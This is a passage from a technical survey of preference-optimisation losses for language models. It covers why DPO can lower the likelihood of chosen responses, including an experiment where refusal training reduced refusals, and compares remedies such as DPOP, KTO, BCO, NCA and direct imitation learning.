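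How much this matters depends on the length of the shared ending. If the two contexts move the same logits and all other words count as one alternative, a unit step changes the log-probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" by −0.02. The same step raises the log-probability of "Positive" by 1 if both opening words started out equally likely, so fifty shared tokens like "sentiment" would cancel the gain. The argument assumes that the shared words are more likely after the chosen opening. If the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 were swapped, the log-probabilities of the shared words would rise.

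Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative. The chosen log-likelihood rose when the response was a single word. It fell when the chosen and rejected responses shared a short ending, and fell further when the shared ending was longer. The token gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, but those for some of the identical words had cosine similarities close to 1.

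In the versions with shared endings, the chosen response's likelihood fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is the reason. The experiment is decent evidence that shared endings make the fall worse, but weaker evidence that the inequality predicts when the fall happens.

### Similar embeddings

Shared endings can't fully explain the fall in the chosen response's likelihood, since Razin and colleagues found large falls with single-token responses. They used a dataset of statements that the model agrees or disagrees with in one word. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of words. The table gives some of the averages.

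| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen probability, start | Lowest point | Other-meaning words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes". They saw similar results with IPO and with models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

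Yet Yuan and colleagues prove that when each response is a single token, the chosen response's likelihood must rise. The results differ because they assume training changes different parameters. A language model converts the prompt into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and holds another vector $W_z$, the unembedding, for each token $z$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. Yuan and colleagues' proof keeps $h$ fixed, and Razin and colleagues also prove that the chosen token's likelihood can't fall under that condition. In ordinary training, $h$ changes too. DPO moves it in the direction $W_w - W_l$, where $w$ is the chosen token and $l$ the rejected one, which raises the logits of tokens whose unembeddings align with that direction.

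In an invented example, the unembedding vectors are (−2, 1) for the chosen response "No", (−2, −1) for the rejected response "Never" and (2, 3) for "Yes". The first coordinate separates disagreement from agreement, and it cancels in the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (0, 2). If $h$ moves by half this difference, (0, 1), the logits change by +1 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". Starting from probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, "No" falls to 0.53 and "Yes" rises to 0.46. The loss still falls, because the margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2. A real update also changes the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up, so whether "No" rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

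For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embeddings as free parameters and derive an approximate score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response's tokens and $H_l$ the same for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and takes only one pass through the data to compute. To test it, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by CHES score, took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each. In every model, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the chosen responses' likelihood fell. That likelihood rose on the lowest-scoring subset and fell severely on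 the highest-scoring one.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict whether the chosen response's likelihood would fall. That likelihood rose at almost every edit distance. This result fits poorly with the shared-token account, perhaps because the two responses in an ordinary preference pair rarely differ by only one word.

CHES partly measures length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If all embeddings were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens paired with a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500. Some of the score's success may therefore come from longer rejected responses lowering the likelihood of the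 chosen ones in this data. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version when they filter data.

### A loss of refusals

In their most worrying experiment, they tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the model wrote two responses and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model on these pairs with DPO.

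Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, as with "Never" and "No", and some of that probability moved to compliant responses.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusals instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusals dropped again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on responses from a variety of models, labelled by human raters, caused no displacement.

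The set-up follows the standard recipe of sampling twice from a partly aligned model and labelling the results, so it isn't contrived. It is unfavourable to DPO, though, because a developer who wanted more refusals would be unlikely to choose pairs in which both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues themselves think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

### The squeezing effect

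Another explanation concerns what happens when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $l$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i.$$

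A token's logit rises more when the token is already more likely, and the step does not target the chosen token directly. The table applies one such step with $\eta = 1$ to two invented distributions.

| Token | Unlikely rejected: before | after | Likely rejected: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| chosen | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| another | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
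| rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

In the first case, the rejected token's probability could fall by only 0.01, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.10, and nearly all of that came from tokens that nobody had labelled as bad. In the second case, the rejected token lost enough probability for the chosen token's probability to rise.

DPO also pushes the chosen token up. If both pushes act on the same logits, the $\pi_i$ terms cancel, so the chosen logit rises, the rejected one falls by the same amount, and the chosen token's probability can't fall. Squeezing can lower the chosen response's likelihood only after the two texts diverge, when the pushes act in different contexts and interact through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for logistic regression and acknowledge that it is more complicated in a real language model.

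Ren and Sutherland therefore looked for squeezing in training runs on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and other text. None of these became more likely during DPO. But the log-probability of the model's top-ranked next token, summed over the positions in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). By comparison, the chosen response's log-likelihood had risen from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. The rise during DPO is what squeezing predicts, and they suggest that squeezing may explain why models repeat themselves after long DPO training.

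Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. The resulting model was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against a model trained the ordinary way, with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT and 60% with Claude. After six, it won 67% and 54%.

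An unlikely rejected response may make displacement worse, but displacement can occur without one. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were the models' own samples, and refusals still dropped sharply. Squeezing is nonetheless a reason to train on a model's own samples, because they tend to be likelier under that model than text from elsewhere.

### Later tests

Researchers were still reporting the fall in 2026, though their text-only tests used language models from 2024. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) gives the log-ratios of all 92,900 chosen responses in TL;DR's training set after DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A significant portion had fallen severely after one epoch, which an average can hide. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the fall is also uneven within responses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few outlier tokens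 with sharp drops accounted for much of it.

The pattern also appears in models that take images as well as text. In *ACPO* (2026), the chosen response's log-ratio under DPO rose briefly and then fell markedly after step 1,000, so a short run could have missed the problem. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in such models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO's shared weight is small for these pairs, but often still too large to suppress the rejected gradient.

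The cause of the fall in likelihood is still disputed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, because pushing down rejected responses quickly amplifies errors there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute the fall to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently. The choice of measure matters a good deal, since edit distance performed much worse than CHES.

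### DPO-Positive

The best-known early remedy came from Pal and colleagues in *Smaug* (2024), before most of these explanations existed. They had seen chosen responses fall when the two responses differed by only a few edits. Their loss, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, it is

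$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\log r_w)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios now changes the loss if $r_w$ is below 1. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, the three states from the Australian example come out as follows.

| State | DPO loss | DPOP loss | DPOP weight, chosen | DPOP weight, rejected |
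|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rejected down | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| both down | 0.095 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the "both down" case, the penalty reduces the margin to zero, and the chosen response gets twice the weight of the rejected one. In general, the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight is $1 + \lambda/\beta$ when the chosen response's probability is below its reference value, and 1 when it is above.

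In the second row of the entanglement table, a ratio of 2 would keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling, which takes a ratio of 1.6, but it also exceeds the upper limit of 1.625. The chosen log-likelihood rises by 2 units and the rejected one by 3, so the margin shrinks during that step. A larger $\lambda$ helps keep the chosen likelihood from falling when the gradients are more closely aligned, but makes this side effect more likely. On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen log-likelihood rose consistently under DPOP. Once the chosen log-likelihood passes the reference level, the penalty disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO again, with one weight for both responses.

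## The first losses with separate terms for good and bad responses, 2024

DPOP fixes a margin loss by adding a penalty. Three losses from between February and April 2024 drop the margin and give each response its own term. They came from behavioural economics, binary classification and a technique for fitting unnormalised models. Two of the losses are density-ratio estimators.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

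Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less to them than the one before, and they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. With the median parameters Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129.

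Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply this idea to language models. The log-ratio takes the place of money, and a sigmoid replaces the original power function, which made training numerically unstable. The loss of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for a single labelled response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is good,} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log r)\big)\big] & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

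The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Sampling from the policy during training would be slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 by default. Each response has its own loss, so the data need not pair chosen responses with rejected ones.

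The derivative of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the gradient weight, with $\beta$ and both constants at 1 and $z_0$ at 0, is

$$\frac{r}{(1+r)^2}.$$

The weight peaks at 0.25 when $r = 1$ and falls on both sides. A chosen response that has dropped to a tenth of its reference probability gets a weight of 0.083, and one that has dropped to a thousandth gets 0.001. The reference point can shrink the weight further. In the "both down" state of the Australian example, using the exact KL divergence of 1.99 as the reference point lowers the chosen response's weight from 0.083 to 0.013.

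KTO therefore gives little weight to the chosen responses that have been displaced most. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the weight vanishes at both extremes and consider this mostly an advantage, because a good response with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO may also neglect examples that are hard but necessary, and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more epochs in that case. But a very low log-ratio can mean either that a response is mislabelled or that it has been displaced. Within a single pair, the chosen response still gets more weight than a rejected one that has fallen further (0.083 against 0.0098 in "both down", with $z_0 = 0$), but the pair as a whole gets little weight compared with the others in its batch.

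KTO isn't a density-ratio estimator. In an estimator, the downward push at any point must be $\hat\rho$ times as strong as the upward push, where $\hat\rho$ is the estimated ratio. KTO gives both pushes the same weight when its constants for good and bad labels are equal. If 60% of the labels on a response are good, the upward pushes therefore always outweigh the downward ones, whereas a logistic estimator would settle at odds of 1.5.

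Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result about labellers who disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer A to B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises A's probability only to 0.39, so the policy still favours B, the minority's choice. A KTO update always raises A's probability relative to B's. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this better worst-case behaviour, though they acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

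KTO did well in its developers' own tests. After KTO training on UltraFeedback, the fine-tuned model behind zephyr-7b-beta solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, compared with 40.0% after DPO. Human judges preferred the KTO version of Mistral 7B to the dataset's own answers in 73% of 214 comparisons, against 62% for DPO. Displacement can still happen with KTO. Its developers warn that too high a learning rate makes the log-ratios of both good and bad responses fall.

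### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels to train a classifier whose logit is $\beta \log r$. Its log loss, for one good and one bad response, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta\log r_l).$$

This loss is the logistic density-ratio estimator with $r^\beta$ as the estimate, good responses in the numerator and bad ones in the denominator. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $1/(1+r_w)$ for the chosen response and $r_l/(1+r_l)$ for the rejected one. The chosen response's weight approaches 1 as its probability falls. KTO multiplies this weight by $r_w/(1+r_w)$, which makes it approach 0 instead.

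The argument that links this loss to DPO takes one line of algebra. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = \log\Big[\Big(1+\frac{1}{r_w}\Big)(1+r_l)\Big] = \log\Big[1 + \frac{r_l}{r_w} + \frac{1}{r_w} + r_l\Big].$$

DPO's loss is $\log(1 + r_l/r_w)$, and the classifier's is $\log(1 + r_l/r_w + 1/r_w + r_l)$. The classifier's loss is always larger, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on DPO's. Jung and colleagues treat the extra terms, $1/r_w + r_l$, as an error to minimise, but they are useful against displacement because they depend on each ratio separately. From "start" to "both down", DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095, while the classifier's rises from 1.39 to 2.41.

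The two losses generally lead to different policies, which the upper bound doesn't rule out. The classifier's target is $r^\beta = p_{\text{good}}/p_{\text{bad}}$, the ratio of the good responses' distribution to the bad ones'. If the reference model generated all the responses, this ratio averages more than 1 over the reference model's samples whenever the two distributions differ. The ratio of a policy to the reference model must average exactly 1 over those samples, so with $\beta = 1$ no policy can match the target.

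Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) is this loss with a shift $\delta$ subtracted from both logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - \beta\log r_l).$$

For a single pair, the error term is smallest when $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two values of $\beta \log r$. BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average for good responses and the average for bad ones, smoothed over recent batches.

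The shift also affects displacement. If each pair had its own midpoint, the loss for $\beta = 1$ would be $2\log(1+\sqrt{r_l/r_w})$, which is again a margin loss. With a shared midpoint, a general fall in log-ratios also lowers $\delta$ and leaves the loss unchanged. Both weights would be 0.24 whether every pair were in "rejected down" or every pair were in "both down". A chosen response still gets extra weight only if it falls further than the rest.

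Jung and colleagues want the loss to let the average log-ratio fall. Over the reference model's own samples, this average is minus a KL divergence, so it must fall if the policy changes at all. They say KTO hinders this by clipping $z_0$ at zero. They are right about the average, but the log-ratios of chosen responses don't have to fall, since those of rejected responses can account for the whole drop.

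In their experiments, the loss with the shift, which constrains absolute likelihoods less, gave better models than the loss without it, as judged by GPT-4o. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two paired datasets. Without the shift, the classifier loss beat supervised fine-tuning but lost to DPO. With the shift, it matched DPO, and KTO generally trailed both. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated on a five-point scale, they counted the top mark as a thumbs-up and everything else as a thumbs-down, and BCO beat DPO on all four models.

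In an experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO's sigmoid did better than BCO's logarithm of a sigmoid, contrary to Jung and colleagues' result. When they put the logarithm into KTO, which gives BCO's loss with KTO's reference point, the score fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The reference point may explain the disagreement, and so may the tests, since Jung and colleagues compared win rates and Ethayarajh and colleagues scored answers to problems.

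### Importance weights for prompts

The bound on DPO's loss assumes that good and bad responses answer the same prompts, which may not be true of real feedback. In UltraFeedback, GPT-3.5's responses to chat prompts get the top mark for helpfulness about half the time, while its answers to factual questions rarely do. A classifier can therefore separate many good examples from bad ones using only the prompt.

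The original 2024 version of BCO corrected for this with importance weights in the traditional statistical sense. It multiplied the loss on each thumbs-down example by the density ratio of its prompt, which is how common such prompts are in the thumbs-up data relative to the thumbs-down data. For example, if chat prompts make up 80% of the thumbs-up data and 20% of the thumbs-down data, a thumbs-down on a chat prompt gets a weight of 4. Jung and colleagues estimated the ratio by logistic classification, using eight regressions on embeddings from a small frozen text-embedding model.

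They tested the parts on the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2, using UltraFeedback's GPT-3.5 responses. The trained model's win rate against those responses was 12.2% with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the importance weights and 16.2% with both. Using a single regression instead of the eight gave 14.6%. They also tried weighting the thumbs-up examples by the inverse ratio, which in principle matches the prompts just as well. This gave the best result on one dataset but a worse result than no weights on another. These results are weak evidence for the weights, and the loss in the paper's 2025 revision has only the shift.

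### Noise contrastive alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive their loss from noise contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training a classifier to separate data from noise. The "data" here are responses from $\pi^*$, the best policy for the RLHF objective, and the "noise" comes from the reference model. This is logistic classification again, with the policy ratio $r$ as the estimate of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $r/(1+r) = \sigma(\log r)$, the loss is

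$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log\sigma(\log r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-\log r)\big].$$

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, but its ratio to the reference model is known to be $e^{s/\tau}/Z$, where $s$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Importance weighting therefore turns the first average into one over the reference model's samples:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{Z}\log\sigma(\log r) + \log\sigma(-\log r)\Big].$$

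With $K$ scored responses to a prompt, their average $e^{s/\tau}$ estimates $Z$. Response $i$ then gets an upward term weighted by its share, $e^{s_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$, and a downward term weighted by $1/K$. A preference pair has no scores, so Chen and colleagues let $\tau$ go to zero, which gives the chosen response the whole share. Scaling the log-ratio by $\beta$, as DPO does, gives the paired loss of noise contrastive alignment (NCA):

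$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\log r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta\log r_l).$$

The chosen response appears in two terms, one that pushes its ratio up and one, with half the coefficient, that pushes it down. With $\beta = 1$ its net weight is $(2-r_w)/(2+2r_w)$, which reaches zero at $r_w = 2$. The rejected response's weight is $r_l/(2+2r_l)$, which pushes its ratio towards zero. The targets, 2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, average 1, as policy ratios should. The relative density ratio with an equal mixture is also capped at 2, and a loss from 2026 is based on that ratio.

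A companion loss, InfoNCA, instead trains the classifier to identify which of the $K$ responses came from $\pi^*$. For a pair with $\tau$ near zero, InfoNCA is exactly DPO, and like DPO it leaves the overall level of the log-ratios free. NCA's optimum fixes that level, which is why Chen and colleagues say that DPO adjusts relative likelihoods and NCA adjusts absolute ones.

This claim depends on setting $\beta$ to 1, as the derivation does but the experiments don't. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's weight reaches zero when $r_w^{0.1} = 2$, or $r_w = 1{,}024$. The loss still pushes the ratios toward a particular level, but they no longer average 1 at that level.

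The table gives each loss's weights at the three states, chosen first and rejected second, with $\beta = 1$ and no shift or reference point.

| State | DPO | KTO | BCO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| rejected down | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.25 / 0.083 | 0.5 / 0.091 | 0.25 / 0.045 |
| both down | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.083 / 0.0098 | 0.91 / 0.0099 | 0.86 / 0.0050 |

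All four losses weight the two responses equally at the start, so for a single pair their first updates point in the same direction. If gradient entanglement lowers the chosen response's probability under DPO, it also does so at first under the other three. BCO and NCA correct this drop only after it has happened.

A small $\beta$ delays the correction. In the second row of the entanglement table, the chosen response's probability stops falling when its weight is 1.6 times the rejected one's. If both probabilities fell at the same rate, NCA would reach that weighting at a policy ratio of 0.77 with $\beta = 1$, but only at 0.07 with $\beta = 0.1$.

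Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the chosen responses fell during training under DPO and rose under NCA. On data with scores, it likewise fell under InfoNCA and rose under NCA.

They suspect this explains NCA's better results on reasoning, where the chosen response is often the correct solution. After training on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, with $\beta = 0.1$, the average scores over eight benchmarks were as follows.

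| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Nearly all of NCA's advantage over DPO for the 7B model comes from three sets of arithmetic word problems. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, NCA scored 26.8 and DPO 31.7. For the larger model, NCA helped mainly by avoiding the damage that DPO did. On general instructions, with two responses per prompt, NCA scored slightly lower than DPO on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4, with 73.2 against 73.8 on MT-bench and 89.9 against 90.7 on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend NCA for maths and coding, and think DPO may be better for tasks without a "golden" answer.

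Jung and colleagues point out that NCA needs several responses to each prompt to estimate $Z$, so it can't learn directly from a single response with a thumbs-up.

### Fixed weights and weights that follow the ratio

KTO's $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can also give good and bad responses different weights, but developers choose them before training and they stay fixed. They mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and *SLIME* (2026) still describes them this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, a range they found by trial, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With ten bad examples for every good one and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15. The researchers suggest favouring the bad examples instead for tasks such as preventing toxic output. When they discarded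 90% of the good examples and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

With balanced data, the choice of $\lambda_D$ matters a good deal. The table shows their scores on UltraFeedback with $\lambda_U = 1$.

| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
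| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A fixed weight takes effect from the first update, when the weights that BCO and NCA derive from the ratio are still equal, so it can stop an early fall in the chosen response's likelihood. But it doesn't adjust to later changes in that likelihood. Doubling $\lambda_D$ doubles KTO's weight on a chosen response at every ratio, so a response that has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability gets a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.001. BCO's original importance weights are also fixed. They come from a density ratio, but that ratio compares prompts and doesn't involve the policy.

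Ethayarajh and colleagues noticed the limitation and proposed, as future work, a larger $\lambda_D$ for good responses whose log-ratio is below the reference point than for those above it. In DPOP, the chosen response's weight jumps in this way when $r_w$ falls below 1, while in BCO and NCA it rises smoothly as the ratio falls.

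## Learning to imitate the chosen responses, March 2025

In March 2025, Xiao and colleagues derived a family of losses similar to BCO and NCA, but from imitation learning instead of classification. In imitation learning, a system learns from examples of expert behaviour instead of from a reward. The expert here is whatever produced the chosen responses. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), trains the policy to match the distribution of those responses, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

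### Reward modelling as imitation

They first argue that RLHF was imitation all along. Take a policy built from scores, $\pi_s = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s}/Z$, which has the form of RLHF's best policy with $\beta = 1$. Fitting the scores to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood gives each chosen response the loss

$$-s(x,y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)},$$

leaving out a constant. The sum covers every response the model could write. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model in it with a distribution that puts half its probability on each response in the pair. The loss becomes

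$$-s_w + \log\big(\tfrac12 e^{s_w} + \tfrac12 e^{s_l}\big) = -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \log 2,$$

which is the usual loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model, minus a constant. The reinforcement learning step then moves the trainable policy towards $\pi_s$. On this account, RLHF learns a distribution that imitates the chosen responses and distils it into a policy.

The account depends on using two responses to represent all possible ones, and this simplification matters even in the Australian example. Suppose the reference model answers the question twice and a labeller picks one answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same rewards as before (2 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and 1 for "I don't know"). The answers then have these probabilities.

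| Response | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | RLHF's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.846 |
| "Sydney" | 0.4 | 0.229 | 0.571 | 0.092 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.062 |

"Sydney" makes up 23% of the chosen responses, mainly because both answers are "Sydney" in 16% of the pairs. A model that perfectly imitated the chosen responses would therefore produce "Sydney" 23% of the time. With enough such pairs, RLHF would recover the differences between the rewards and reduce that to 9%. RLHF goes well beyond imitation here, so the claimed equivalence between the two is better as a motivation for DIL than as a description of RLHF.

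### From a KL divergence to a ratio estimator

DIL's stated objective is to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{chosen}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the reverse KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the chosen responses instead of the policy's own. Both are zero when the two distributions match, but minimising them leads to different approximations when the model can't match the chosen distribution exactly.

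Suppose the chosen responses to some prompt are half formal and half casual, apart from 0.1% gibberish, and the model can learn only two policies. The broad one writes 40% formal answers, 40% casual answers and 20% gibberish. The narrow one writes 98.9% formal answers, 1% casual answers and 0.1% gibberish. The forward divergence is lower for the broad policy (0.22 versus 1.61), while the reverse divergence is lower for the narrow one (0.64 versus 0.88). Xiao and colleagues consider the narrow kind of solution better for alignment, and offer this as the reason supervised fine-tuning does worse than RLHF.

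Nobody can evaluate $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ directly. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns the problem into maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log\rho\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log density ratio as the reward. A response gets a positive reward if it is more common among the chosen responses than in the reference model's output. In the example, the rewards are 0.30 for "Canberra", −0.56 for "Sydney" and −0.05 for "I don't know".

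One could now estimate $\rho$ with the estimators that Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori had unified, and then run reinforcement learning. The exact solution of the RLHF objective makes the second step unnecessary. The best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\rho/Z$, and its normalising constant is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\rho = \sum_y \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x) = 1.$$

Xiao and colleagues call this solution self-normalised because $\log Z(x)$ is zero. DPO needs a margin to cancel this term, which is unknown in its case. Here, the policy ratio $r$ equals $\rho$ for each response at the optimum. They therefore substitute $r$ for the estimate $\hat\rho$ and train the policy with the ratio estimator's loss.

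From this step on, the policy minimises a Bregman divergence between $\rho$ and $r$, averaged over the reference model's samples, instead of the reverse KL divergence. With the unbounded KL loss, one of DIL's three losses, this equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the forward divergence of supervised fine-tuning. No convex function would give the reverse divergence, because a Bregman loss is linear in the unknown $\rho$, apart from a constant, while the reverse divergence depends on its logarithm. The change wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a perfect model, since all these divergences have the same minimum. But the argument for the reverse divergence was about what happens when data is limited or the model is imperfect, and it doesn't apply to DIL's losses.

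### Three losses and their weights

DIL uses the chosen responses as samples from the ratio's numerator. The denominator is the reference model, but DIL uses the rejected responses for it. With a convex function $h$, the Bregman loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL}} = h'(r_l)\,r_l - h(r_l) - h'(r_w).$$

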